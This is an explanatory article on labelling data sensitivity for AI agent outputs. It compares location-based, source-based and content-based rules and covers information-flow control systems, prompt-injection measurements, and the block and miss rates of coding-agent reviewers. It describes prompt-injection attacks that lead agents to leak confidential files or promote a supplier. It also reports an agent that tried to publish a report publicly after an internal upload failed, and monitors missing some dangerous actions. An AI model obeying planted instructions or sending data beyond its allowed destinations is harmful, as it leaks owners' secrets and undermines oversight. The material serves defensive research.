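# Should data sensitivity labels depend on provenance in agentic workflows?

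## What the question is and the ideas it rests on

A sensitivity label, such as Public or Confidential, sets who may receive a piece of data and how they may handle it. Governments and companies have used such labels for decades on documents that people write. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by using software tools, now write many of these documents too. An agent can draw on a public website and a private file within the same minute, so it is less obvious what the label on the finished document should depend on. It could depend on where the agent did the work, or on provenance, the record of which sources and steps produced the data.

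### One brief, four variants

An analyst at a manufacturing company wants to compare three suppliers, all of them listed on a stock exchange. The analyst gives the job to an agent in the company's workspace, meaning the folder, repository or company account in which the agent may work. The agent reads the suppliers' annual reports and some news pages, writes a two-page brief and saves it. The analyst then asks the agent to post the brief on a public page. Whether the post should go through depends on details that may not be visible in the brief:

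- Variant A: the agent read only public pages.
- Variant B: earlier in the session the agent had also opened an internal price list, with the prices the company pays.
- Variant C: one of the web pages carried a planted instruction, written for AI systems to obey.
- Variant D: the analyst's request revealed that the company plans to acquire one of the three suppliers.

The brief could be word for word the same in A and B, so an inspector with only the file could not tell which session produced it. With only the session log, the inspector could see that the agent opened the price list, but not whether the list affected the brief. Variant D poses a different problem because a long passage on who owns one supplier's shares could reveal the plan, even if every sentence in the brief comes from an annual report.

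### What a label does in practice

Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, a guide for administrators, compares a label to a stamp. Each document or email carries at most one label from the organisation. The label is stored as clear text in the file's metadata, so it stays with the file when the file is moved, and other companies' software can read it. Depending on the administrator's settings, a Confidential label can encrypt the file so that only certain people can open it, limit what those people may do with it, and add a watermark to the pages. Labels are ranked by sensitivity, and by default a user who changes Confidential to Public must give a reason, which administrators can read later.

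For an agent, a label's most important effect is at a sink, a point where data leaves the agent's control, such as an email, an upload or a public post. Microsoft lets administrators write blocking rules that test for a label in email, shared files, web uploads and its Copilot assistant. *Data Loss Prevention*, a template from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), contains a simple rule of this kind. If someone shares an item carrying any PROTECTED label with people outside the organisation, the system blocks those people from accessing it.

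A rule that checks only the label ignores the text, so a wrong label leads to a wrong decision. It does have one advantage over content inspection, which decides a label by examining the data itself. When an encrypted file passes through web traffic, Microsoft's rules can still match its label, but rules that search the text for sensitive information don't work.

Administrators can also label a container, such as a team site or a shared workspace. Microsoft explains that this label controls who can enter the container and how people may share what is inside, but it does not label the files themselves, so even within one vendor's system, a container and its files have separate sensitivity settings.

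### How the agent works

Most agents follow a design that *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes as the agent loop. The analyst's request starts a conversation history, and the program around the model sends the whole history to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to call a tool, for instance to fetch a web page. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer.

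This growing history is the agent's context. By the time the agent writes the brief, its context holds the request, the annual reports, the news pages and, in variant B, the price list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, explains that the model takes in all of the text as a single stream, and that working out which sources shaped a given output is still a research challenge. This is a problem for labels because an engineer cannot trace a value through a language model the way they can follow one from variable to variable in an ordinary program.

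The context can also be an incomplete record of the data an agent handles. Many agents can run commands on a computer, and a command can copy a private file into a new document without the model receiving the contents. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a command line that monitors which files and network addresses each command touches and labels the results accordingly. This is an example of information-flow control, which means attaching labels to data, carrying them through every step, and checking them before the data leaves.

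### Who may read it and who could have written it

Confidentiality concerns who may read a piece of data, and integrity concerns who could have written or changed it. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) illustrates the difference with a payroll, where confidentiality keeps an employee from finding out the boss's salary and integrity keeps an employee from changing their own. A full label therefore combines a confidentiality label, which specifies the permitted readers, with an integrity label, which records whether someone untrusted could have influenced the data.

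A web page is public because anyone may read it, and untrusted because its author may be a stranger, a competitor or a fraudster. Costa and colleagues label web search results this way, and they label results from a corporate database confidential and trusted. The other two combinations are also fairly common. The company's own press release is public and trusted, while a private offer emailed by a supplier is confidential and untrusted.

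Integrity was a concern well before language models. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force, extended computer security from controlling the spread of information to protecting its validity. It also described an indirect threat, in which an attacker supplies data that damages whoever later relies on it. Guarding against this threat requires a system to know "the ultimate source and transfer path" of the data at each access, which is a reason to record provenance even when the data isn't secret.

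Variant C is an indirect threat of this kind. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, to make the agent act for the attacker. This works because the model receives the analyst's request and the web pages in the same stream, with no dependable boundary between instructions and data. Kim and colleagues describe a task much like the supplier brief, in which a user asks an agent to find related work on the web and compare it with a confidential project. One downloaded paper contains an instruction to install a comparison tool. The agent obeys, which is a failure of integrity, and runs the tool on the confidential design document. The tool then sends the document to the attacker's server, which is a failure of confidentiality.

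Planted instructions already appear on the open web, but they are rare. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known wordings and confirmed such instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Two further indexes brought the total to roughly 15,400 instructions on 11,700 pages. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. In tests on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models given the page as plain text, and fell to about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

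An average over the whole web probably understates the risk to a supplier comparison, because suppliers have a stake in the result. About a tenth of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were attempts to manipulate someone's reputation. One template, used on 540 pages, contained instructions for AI systems to treat the page as the authority on its topic and trust no other source. In a scan published in April 2026, Google also found businesses trying to get AI assistants to promote them over others. Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, most of them crude. Both teams searched for familiar phrasings, so they could have missed injections worded in new ways.

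The most likely harm in variant C is therefore that a brief describing one supplier too favorably goes out under the company's name. A confidentiality check would not catch this because the brief contains nothing secret.

### Combining labels

When an agent merges several sources, something has to merge their labels as well. In 1976 Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out the rule that most later systems use. It starts from a set of labels and an ordering on them. In today's notation, A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. The join of two labels, written A ⊔ B, is the label for anything derived from both. It must be at least as restrictive as each input:

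A ⊑ A ⊔ B and B ⊑ A ⊔ B

It must also be no more restrictive than that requires. Any place that may receive each input separately may receive the combination:

if A ⊑ C and B ⊑ C, then A ⊔ B ⊑ C

The join is thus the least restrictive label that respects both inputs. Denning showed that, under a few mild assumptions such as a finite number of labels, the labels form what mathematicians call a lattice. As a result, the order in which an agent reads its sources does not affect the final label.

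Two levels are enough to see it work. Let L stand for public and H for confidential, with L ⊑ H. Then L ⊔ L = L, and any combination that includes an H comes out as H. Integrity works the same way with T for trusted, U for untrusted and T ⊑ U, because one untrusted contributor is enough to make a document untrusted. Suppose the agent builds a spreadsheet with one column from an annual report on the web, labelled (L, U), and one column from the internal price list, labelled (H, T). The label of the spreadsheet is

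(L, U) ⊔ (H, T) = (H, U)

The price list makes the spreadsheet confidential and the web page makes it untrusted, so it is more restricted than either source. Labels can also be lists of permitted readers, and the join then keeps only the people on both lists. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which describes a privacy safeguard for agents, applies the same principle to personal records by requiring authorisation for both records before a summary of them is released.

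The calculation is only as accurate as the labels that go into it. Costa and colleagues treat the user's request as trusted and public by default, although their system accepts other labels. With that default, the acquisition plan in variant D would enter the session labeled public.

A join of public labels is always public, however revealing the combined data is. Denning mentions a database in which names carry one label and salaries another, and points out that a system can control the pairing separately. But someone has to see in advance that the pairing is sensitive and give it a label of its own.

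Information can also influence a result without being copied into it, which Denning calls implicit flow. If a program sets b to zero only when a is zero, b can reveal something about a even though the program never copies a into b. In variant B, the agent might rank a supplier last because of what it saw in the price list. A careful reader of the brief would then learn something about the prices, even though none appear in it. Sandhu gives the traditional response, which is that if we don't know what a program does, we should assume every possible flow actually occurs. This is safe, but it also marks as confidential many files that the confidential source did not influence.

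### Three views and two kinds of error

Denning's model allows two kinds of storage, one whose label stays fixed and one whose label changes with its contents. People who disagree about agents' output are partly disagreeing about which of these a workspace should resemble, and partly about whether either is the right model. Their positions come down to three:

- Location decides: whatever an agent makes in a private workspace is private, no matter what it read.
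- Sources decide: the label of an artifact, meaning a file, message or other output from an agent, is the join of the labels of everything that went into it.
- Content and recipient decide: the right handling depends on what the artifact reveals and who will receive it.

Each view can allow declassification, a deliberate and authorised lowering of a confidentiality label, so the dispute is mainly about which label an artifact should start with.

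A rule can fail by holding back harmless material or by releasing sensitive material. The location rule makes the first error if it keeps the variant A brief off the public page, and a source rule makes the second if it releases the variant D brief because every page the agent read was public. Kim and colleagues show both errors in an example using sandboxes, which are fixed limits on the files and network addresses an agent can reach. A strict sandbox stops the attack but also prevents the agent from finishing the comparison, while a lax one lets the agent finish but allows the design document to leak. Adjusting the list of permitted addresses does not solve the problem, because fetching a page from a public site is normally harmless and leaks data only when the requested address contains confidential text.

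Wrongly releasing the brief is harder to undo than wrongly withholding it. If the system withholds it, the analyst will notice and can ask for its release, although frequent mistakes of this sort add to label creep, the build-up of restrictive labels until most outputs carry them. Kim and colleagues designed their command line around this difference in reversibility. It holds file changes in a separate area and checks them after the command has run, when it can still discard them. It checks network requests before they go out, because it cannot take back information that a remote server has received.

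## The view that everything in a private workspace is private

On the location view, the supplier brief is private as soon as the agent saves it in the company's workspace, and it stays private until someone authorized to release it does so. It doesn't matter which pages the agent read.

### The case for location

A file's location is one of the few facts about it that a program can check with near certainty. The program around the agent can detect which folder the agent is writing to, but no one can yet reliably determine which sources shaped a language model's output. Labeling by location does not require the agent to report what it read, so a mistaken or manipulated report cannot change the label.

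The rule also works well when records are missing. Suppose a command copied figures from the internal price list into the brief without the model receiving them. A location rule would keep the brief private, whereas a rule based on sources could treat it as public because no confidential source appears in the agent's context.

Labeling by location protects the analyst's choices as well as the facts. Every figure in the brief may come from an annual report, but the company has not published its interest in these three suppliers or the criteria it used to compare them. In variant D, where the request reveals a planned acquisition, the rule keeps the brief inside the company even if nobody notices the hint of the acquisition.

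Another argument for this view rests on the definition of "public". Microsoft's *Start with default labeling*, a guide for administrators, reserves the Public label for business data "prepared and approved for public consumption". By that definition, a draft is not public until the organisation approves its release, even if it consists entirely of published facts.

### Workspace boundaries in coding agents

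Coding agents, which write and run software for developers, already use defaults of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a setting that lets the company's coding agent, Claude Code, work without asking the user to approve each step. An automated reviewer blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. At launch, the reviewer trusted only the repository the user was working in, meaning the project's folder and its change history. It treated everything else as external until the user listed it.

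In one case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent wanted to share a script for debugging and prepared a command to post it as a Gist, a snippet on the code-hosting site GitHub. Auto mode blocks this because "the user may consider the contents to be confidential". Under this reasoning, uncertainty about the user's wishes is enough to block the post, whether or not the script contains a secret and regardless of where the code came from.

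Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later case that is closer to the supplier brief because it involves a report. An agent failed to upload the report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

The current defaults are slightly broader. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the reviewer trusts the working directory and the repository's configured remotes (its copies on other servers). It treats a repository as private unless there is evidence otherwise, and public snippet services as external until someone names one as trusted. Administrators can also list where sensitive data is kept, so that the reviewer protects those locations "instead of guessing from content".

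These rules restrict what leaves the workspace much more than what enters it. Anthropic allows read-only web requests by default, so an agent could collect the suppliers' annual reports and face restrictions only when it tried to post the brief.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a firmer boundary. By default, its commands have no network access and can write only inside the workspace, and the agent needs approval to go further (OpenAI, *Agent approvals & security*). On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces these limits, so no model has to judge whether a file is sensitive. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, prefers this kind of control because it produces the same result every time, while a model's judgement may not.

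### How often auto mode makes mistakes

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March and August 2026. The August tests included attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

| What Anthropic measured | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (March) | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (March) | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 5.7% |
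| Overeager actions missed (March) | 52 real actions | 17% |
| Dangerous commands missed (August) | 1,053 commands from a study with paid testers | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks missed (August) | Synthetic attacks, including data leaks | 12% before changes to auto mode, 7% after |

The 0.4% figure covers all of auto mode's block rules, including those on deleting files and changing live systems. Most calls in a coding session probably don't send a file to anyone, so the error rate for harmless sharing could be much higher. If 100 of the 10,000 calls were harmless attempts to share something and auto mode blocked 20 of them, the error rate for harmless sharing would be 20%, but those errors would add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. Anthropic did not break the figure down by rule, and in August it published no new rate for wrongly blocked actions.

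The 5.7% figure is more relevant to leaks. The test attempts, many of them disguised, included credentials embedded in web addresses and sensitive data sent to outside servers. But the figure doesn't measure how auto mode would treat a brief made entirely from public pages.

Wrongly blocking an agent from sharing data may also be more disruptive now than in March, when the agent could usually find another way to continue after one failed attempt. Anthropic has since added data exfiltration (sending data outside without authorisation) to the actions that auto mode is designed never to approve. A user who wants such an action to go ahead must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

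### Default labels in document libraries

SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, applies the same idea to documents. An administrator can give a document library a default label, which SharePoint then puts on new and edited files without inspecting their contents. Microsoft calls this "location-based labeling". If the library's default is Confidential and someone saves a file there that was given the lower label General by default, SharePoint changes the label to Confidential.

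SharePoint's default library label can raise a document's existing label but never lower it, and it never replaces a label that a person chose by hand. A document that an employee has marked Public stays Public in a Confidential library. This is a weaker version of the location view, in which the library supplies the starting label and a person's decision takes precedence.

At first, the default label did not apply to untouched files already in a library. In its product roadmap entry *Apply default SharePoint library labels to data at rest*, Microsoft set July 2026 as the date for extending the default to these files.

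Microsoft also recommends a restrictive default for files in general. In its suggested setup, new documents are labelled Confidential and are open to all employees, and a separate rule blocks sharing outside the company. Emails start with the less restrictive General label. Microsoft argues that organisations struggle to get people to label files by hand, so it is easier to protect everything and teach staff how to make exceptions. In one of its examples, an employee who wants to share a file externally reads it, decides that it isn't confidential, lowers the label to General and sends it.

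That exception works because a person reads the file before lowering its label. It becomes less dependable when an agent produces many files and asks for many exceptions.

### Public copies and approval fatigue

The location rule can give absurd results. If the agent saves a supplier's annual report in the workspace, the copy becomes private although anyone can download the original. A defender can reply that this does little harm, because the analyst can send a link to the original and the company may have good reason not to reveal which reports it collects. This reply is convincing for copies but much less so for the brief, which has no public original to link to. Labelling both the copy and the brief as Confidential also makes the label less useful for picking out the price list, which is part of the wider problem with over-labelling.

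A more practical objection is that a rule that stops harmless actions will teach people to approve everything. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. These numbers alone aren't evidence of carelessness, since users should approve harmless requests. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people evidently do push back when the question seems worth their attention.

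An experiment commissioned by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But that doesn't easily explain why the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests they approve.

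Some users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report a similar problem at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had given Codex permission to run any command beginning with "python". A strict boundary can therefore protect a company less than a looser one that its staff would keep switched on.

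Defenders of location can answer that the company should ask people less often. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 720 needed permission to cross the boundary. An automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and had to stop and ask the user in the other three. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to the feature, recommends adjusting the boundary if too many routine actions need review, for example by adding a folder that the agent often needs.

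Automated review relieves much of the prompt fatigue, but it gives up some of the simplicity that made location attractive. Location determines only which actions get reviewed, and the reviewer then considers what the user intended and what harm the action could do. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that automated review is better than constant prompts but notes that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

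### Material from elsewhere

A workspace's label reflects what its owner expected to keep there, and files from elsewhere may need a different one. If someone copies a highly confidential contract into a library whose default is Confidential, a rule based only on location would lower the contract's protection. SharePoint keeps the higher label if the contract already has it, but an unlabelled copy would receive only the library's default. Microsoft acknowledges that default labels do not account for contents that need more protection, and recommends adding content inspection and encouraging people to correct labels by hand.

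Anthropic's rules for Claude Code also consider more than location. They allow confidential material in a private repository, but the fact that the repository is private does not make it acceptable to put passwords, personal data or data entrusted by others there. The reviewer also treats content that the agent first read outside the repository as not belonging to it. This matters most when the repository is public, because the agent may publish the project's own work but not confidential material from another project. These additions are sensible, but the rule about outside content requires knowing something about where the content came from, which a location rule was meant to make unnecessary.

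Files can also leave the workspace. *Configure SharePoint with a sensitivity label to extend permissions to downloaded documents* describes a Microsoft setting that keeps a library's access restrictions on a file after someone downloads it. Those restrictions still come from the library where the file started.

Location is least useful for judging integrity. In variant C, the brief sits in a trusted workspace but may repeat claims that a supplier planted on a web page. The default auto mode rules that Willison reproduced address this problem for software by treating code from an outside repository as untrusted even after an agent copies it onto the user's computer. Applying the same principle to the brief would again require tracking its sources.

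### The verdict on variant A

Under the location view, the variant A brief is private, even though the agent read only public pages. The agent is not allowed to decide for itself that the brief is harmless. The analyst's request to post it counts as a release only if the company has given the analyst authority to release it.

With Microsoft's suggested defaults, the brief would start as Confidential. The analyst would read it, change the label to Public, give a reason for the change and then post it. Claude Code is less convenient because, by default, Anthropic blocks content from a private repository from reaching any public page. If the reviewer applied a rule that users can override, a request naming the brief and the destination page could be enough. If it treated the post as data exfiltration, the analyst would have to leave auto mode or post the brief personally.

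For variant A, this delay keeps nothing secret except the company's interest in the suppliers. The same delay would stop the variant B brief, which might reflect the internal price list, from reaching the public. But whoever approves the release may be unable to tell the two briefs apart without a record of what the agent read.

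## The view that a label should follow the sources

On the source view, the supplier brief takes its label from what the agent read, regardless of which folder it ends up in. The brief is public from the start if the agent read only public pages, as in variant A, and confidential if the agent also opened the internal price list, as in variant B.

### The case for sources

On this view, if every source was public, including the analyst's request, the brief can't contain a secret from any of them, so keeping it inside the company protects nothing. Withholding the brief also leads to requests for release, each of which adds to approval fatigue.

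The same reasoning can make a source rule stricter than a location rule when a source is confidential. Suppose the agent in variant B saves the brief in a folder that the company shares with outside consultants. A location rule would give the brief the folder's label, so the consultants could read a ranking based on the prices the company pays. A source rule would keep the price list's restriction on the brief.

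Costa and colleagues give the argument a precise form. Take two versions of the company's data, d₁ and d₂, with the same public data but different price lists, and write d₁ ≈ d₂ to say that their public parts match. Let g be the combined effect of the agent's tool calls on the data. A property called explicit secrecy then requires that

if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

If the agent makes the same tool calls, the public data looks the same whatever the prices were, so nobody can work out the prices by reading it. Costa and colleagues show that a program can enforce this property by tracking labels and checking them before each tool call. An outsider might still infer something about the prices from which calls the agent chose to make.

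### How FIDES carries labels

Their system, FIDES (short for Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), leaves the language model as it is and adds label handling to the program around it. The program works in five steps:

1. It attaches a label to whatever a tool returns. The label can cover the whole result or a single field, so an email's date can be trusted while its text is not.
2. It keeps a running label for the conversation. When a new message arrives, it replaces the running label with the join of that label and the message's own.
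3. It gives the model's reply the label of the whole conversation, because it cannot tell which part of the conversation shaped the reply.
4. When the model requests a tool, it compares the labels with the policy for that tool and runs the tool only if they comply.
5. It labels anything the tool writes with the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. A saved file therefore keeps its restrictions when the agent opens it again.

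The model does not control the joins or the checks. A persuasive web page might lead the model to classify a file as harmless, but this would not change the file's label.

Costa and colleagues build their rules from two basic policies. The first permits consequential actions, such as making a payment or deleting a file, only in a trusted context. The second protects confidentiality by letting data go only to people who are allowed to read it.

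### The labels of the three briefs

With the default labels, the analyst's request is public and trusted (L, T), the web pages are public and untrusted (L, U), and the price list is confidential and trusted (H, T). If the agent reads everything directly into its context, the labels are:

Variant A: (L, T) ⊔ (L, U) = (L, U)

Variant B: (L, T) ⊔ (L, U) ⊔ (H, T) = (H, U)

Variant C: (L, T) ⊔ (L, U) = (L, U)

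| Variant | Label | Confidentiality check for a public post | Integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: public pages only | (L, U) | Passes | Fails |
| B: price list opened as well | (H, U) | Fails | Fails |
| C: planted instruction on a page | (L, U) | Passes | Fails |

The confidentiality check separates A from B, as it should under the source view. But all three contexts are untrusted, so if the company treats posting as a consequential action, the integrity check blocks all three briefs.

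FIDES gives variants A and C the same label because it bases the label on who could have written a page and does not check for attacks. It therefore doesn't have to recognise planted instructions, which is hard to do reliably, but a harmless news page blocks the post just as a malicious one would.

The outcome therefore depends on which checks the company attaches to each sink. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let the email and chat tools run if either check passed. Payments, password changes, web posts and most other actions required a trusted context, while adding people to a calendar event required both checks to pass. Under these rules, the agent could send the variant A brief as a chat message but not post it on a web page. Even the chat message would fail if it included links from the untrusted pages. The confidentiality check rejected such links because they can carry data to an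 attacker's server.

### Keeping web text away from the planner

Variant A can pass the integrity check if FIDES keeps the web text out of the context of the planner, the model that decides which tool to call next. Simon Willison proposed the underlying idea in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, in which the model that has tools does not read untrusted text, and a quarantined model without tools reads it instead.

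For the supplier brief, this would work as follows:

1. The agent fetches the annual reports and news pages. Their labels would make the planner's context untrusted, so the program stores the text in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to compare the suppliers using those variables. The program stores the finished brief in another variable, labelled (L, U).
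3. The planner requests a post to the page that the analyst named, giving the variable as the text. The program inserts the brief itself when it makes the call.

The planner's context stays at (L, T) throughout, so the decision to post is trusted even though the text is not. A policy that requires the decision and destination to be trusted, but not the text, would allow the variant A brief. The strictest form, which requires every argument to be trusted, would block it.

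In variant C, the planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model, so it can't make the agent open the price list or post to a different page, but it can still distort the brief. Costa and colleagues describe an email that tells the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. One attack in their tests tried to make the agent recommend a particular travel destination, and FIDES does not defend against this because the attack changes only the wording of the answer. A planted claim that one supplier is the most reliable could reach the brief in the same way. The brief would still carry its untrusted label, which the program could show to the analyst or use to block the post.

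Variables also let FIDES treat variant B more precisely. FIDES is designed to hide both confidential and untrusted results, although the tests hid only untrusted ones. If the agent opened the price list for another purpose and never passed it to the quarantined model, the brief is labeled (L, U), and the company can publish it.

If the agent did use the price list for the comparison, the brief is (H, U). The rule for web posts in the tests would allow the agent to post this brief, because it checks only whether the decision to post is trusted. Costa and colleagues justify such rules by assuming that a release of confidential data in a trusted context is intentional. That assumption is doubtful here, because the analyst asked for the post but may not know that the prices influenced the ranking. To keep the variant B brief private, the company would have to require both checks for public posts.

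Hiding text limits what the planner can do. If its next step depends on a page's contents, the planner can open the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label. It can also query the quarantined model for a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and a policy may place fewer restrictions on that answer.

### Lists of permitted readers

Two levels of confidentiality are too coarse for many decisions inside a company. FIDES can instead label data with the set of people permitted to read it. When data from several sources is combined, FIDES intersects their sets and allows a message if all of its recipients are in the result.

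Suppose the analyst and a buyer may read the price list. Anyone may read the web pages, so the variant B brief gets the label

everyone ∩ {analyst, buyer} = {analyst, buyer}

The agent can email the brief to the buyer but cannot post it publicly. If the agent also reads a contract that only the analyst and a lawyer may see, the set of permitted readers shrinks to {analyst}. The agent then cannot automatically send the brief to the buyer or the lawyer, because each could learn something from a document they have no right to read.

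The same calculation can catch honest mistakes. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article on putting these ideas into products, describes an agent that answers emails for a user named Alex. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has written to Alex as well. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

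The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco without review. If Priya had copied Marco on the original email, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply. Neither case involves an attacker, and every email is in the same inbox, so a single label for the inbox would be the same in both. The rule would also require review of a reply to Priya, even if it contained only her own figures, because the agent had read Marco's email.

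The accuracy of a reader list depends on the information used to build it. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but they note that someone may have shared the email more widely since. The label would then be stricter than necessary.

### Tests against prompt injection

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a workplace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, which are goals an attacker tries to make the agent carry out. They paired each user task with every injection task in the same setting.

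In the first version of the FIDES paper, from May 2025, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent using GPT-4o without policy checks. Hiding untrusted text in variables reduced the number to 21, about the same as the 20 for a defence in which the model discards the tools it doesn't need. With policy checks on, no attacks succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES.

These counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues reviewed by hand and judged not to be real successes. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks. In some of the excluded cases, AgentDojo had counted a tool call that the policy blocked. In others, the attack achieved something the policy allowed, such as creating a calendar event with no other participants.

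Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels relied on advance knowledge of where the attacks would appear, which a company would not have. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but little evidence of how often a company would get them right. It also doesn't show whether the confidentiality labels on ordinary outputs would be sensible, since the attacks mostly test whether outsiders can control the agent.

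Security had a substantial cost in completed tasks. These are the rates without attacks:

| Agent and model | Workplace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks, GPT-4o | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks, GPT-4o | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks, GPT-4o | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Basic, no checks, o1 | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
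| Basic, with checks, o1 | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES, with checks, o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Many of the failures occurred because the policy worked as intended. In several banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent when the file is untrusted. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on what it has read.

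The travel tasks are a better guide to the supplier brief because in 90% of them, as with the brief, the agent can plan its tool calls in advance and needs a model only to process the text. The basic agent with checks did well on these tasks because many of the travel tools could run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaked. FIDES did worse because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, but the gap narrowed from 32 percentage points to seven with o1, OpenAI's stronger reasoning model.

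### Newer models and fewer approvals

GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, so these completion rates are a poor guide to current agents. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) repeated the AgentDojo tests with later models, including GPT-5. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, but the results show how much of the earlier loss came from the models' limitations.

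Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair to label tracking because it compares an agent that follows strict rules without help to an unprotected agent that can do anything. In practice, a company would probably make the unprotected agent ask a person before each consequential action. They therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed on the tasks it completed.

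| Agent, using GPT-5 | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic, asks only when a label check fails | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Prudentia extends FIDES. It gives the planner the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid opening untrusted text that would block a later step. It also lets the planner ask the user to vouch for untrusted data. For example, if an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions.

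The large drop in approvals came from this awareness of the rules. FIDES alone completed more tasks than the basic agent with label checks, but it needed about as many approvals. For a company worried about approval fatigue, label tracking is much more useful if the agent can take the labels into account when it plans.

No people took part in this experiment. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve every blocked call in a successful task and stop every attack, so their result of no successful attacks on AgentDojo follows from the experiment's design. The assumption about attacks is generous, given how rarely the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. Fewer prompts might make people more attentive, but the experiment didn't test this.

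They did measure attacks on another benchmark, WASP, which uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. No attack succeeded against Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. But the user tasks were easy for this kind of defence, because posting a comment or voting for a post does not require the planner to read what strangers have written.

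Keeping text in variables added model calls, but they were cheap. With GPT-4o, Kolluri and colleagues estimated an average cost of 0.4 to 1.1 cents per task for the basic agent with label checks, 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia, depending on the type of task.

### Tracking individual values

CaMeL, a research system from 2025, tracks individual values instead of keeping a single label for the conversation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that CaMeL separates planning from data processing. An interpreter runs the plan, records which values depend on which others, and checks the policies when the plan calls a tool. *PACE* (2026), a paper on another defence for agents, notes that the plan comes from the user's trusted request.

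For the supplier brief, the plan would be a short program that fetches the reports, compares them and posts the result. If another line of the program opened the price list but the comparison did not use it, the brief would not depend on the price list and could be posted. If the comparison did use the price list, the list's restrictions would also apply to the brief. A single label for the whole conversation would make the brief confidential in both cases.

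FIDES can draw the same distinction when it keeps the price list in a variable. The two systems differ more in how they handle unexpected tool results. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas the FIDES planner can open a variable, which then restricts what it can do. Suppose an annual report mentions a correction on another page. The FIDES planner could read this and fetch the correction, but its context would then be untrusted. CaMeL would fetch the correction only if the original plan had allowed for it.

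Both designs are awkward for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because such an agent must see the screen to decide where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that the FIDES planner could get no information about its surroundings if the program hid every result. The researchers relaxed FIDES so that the planner could receive yes-or-no answers about the screen. They also limited the number of steps, because a planner can reconstruct everything in a hidden variable from enough yes-or-no answers.

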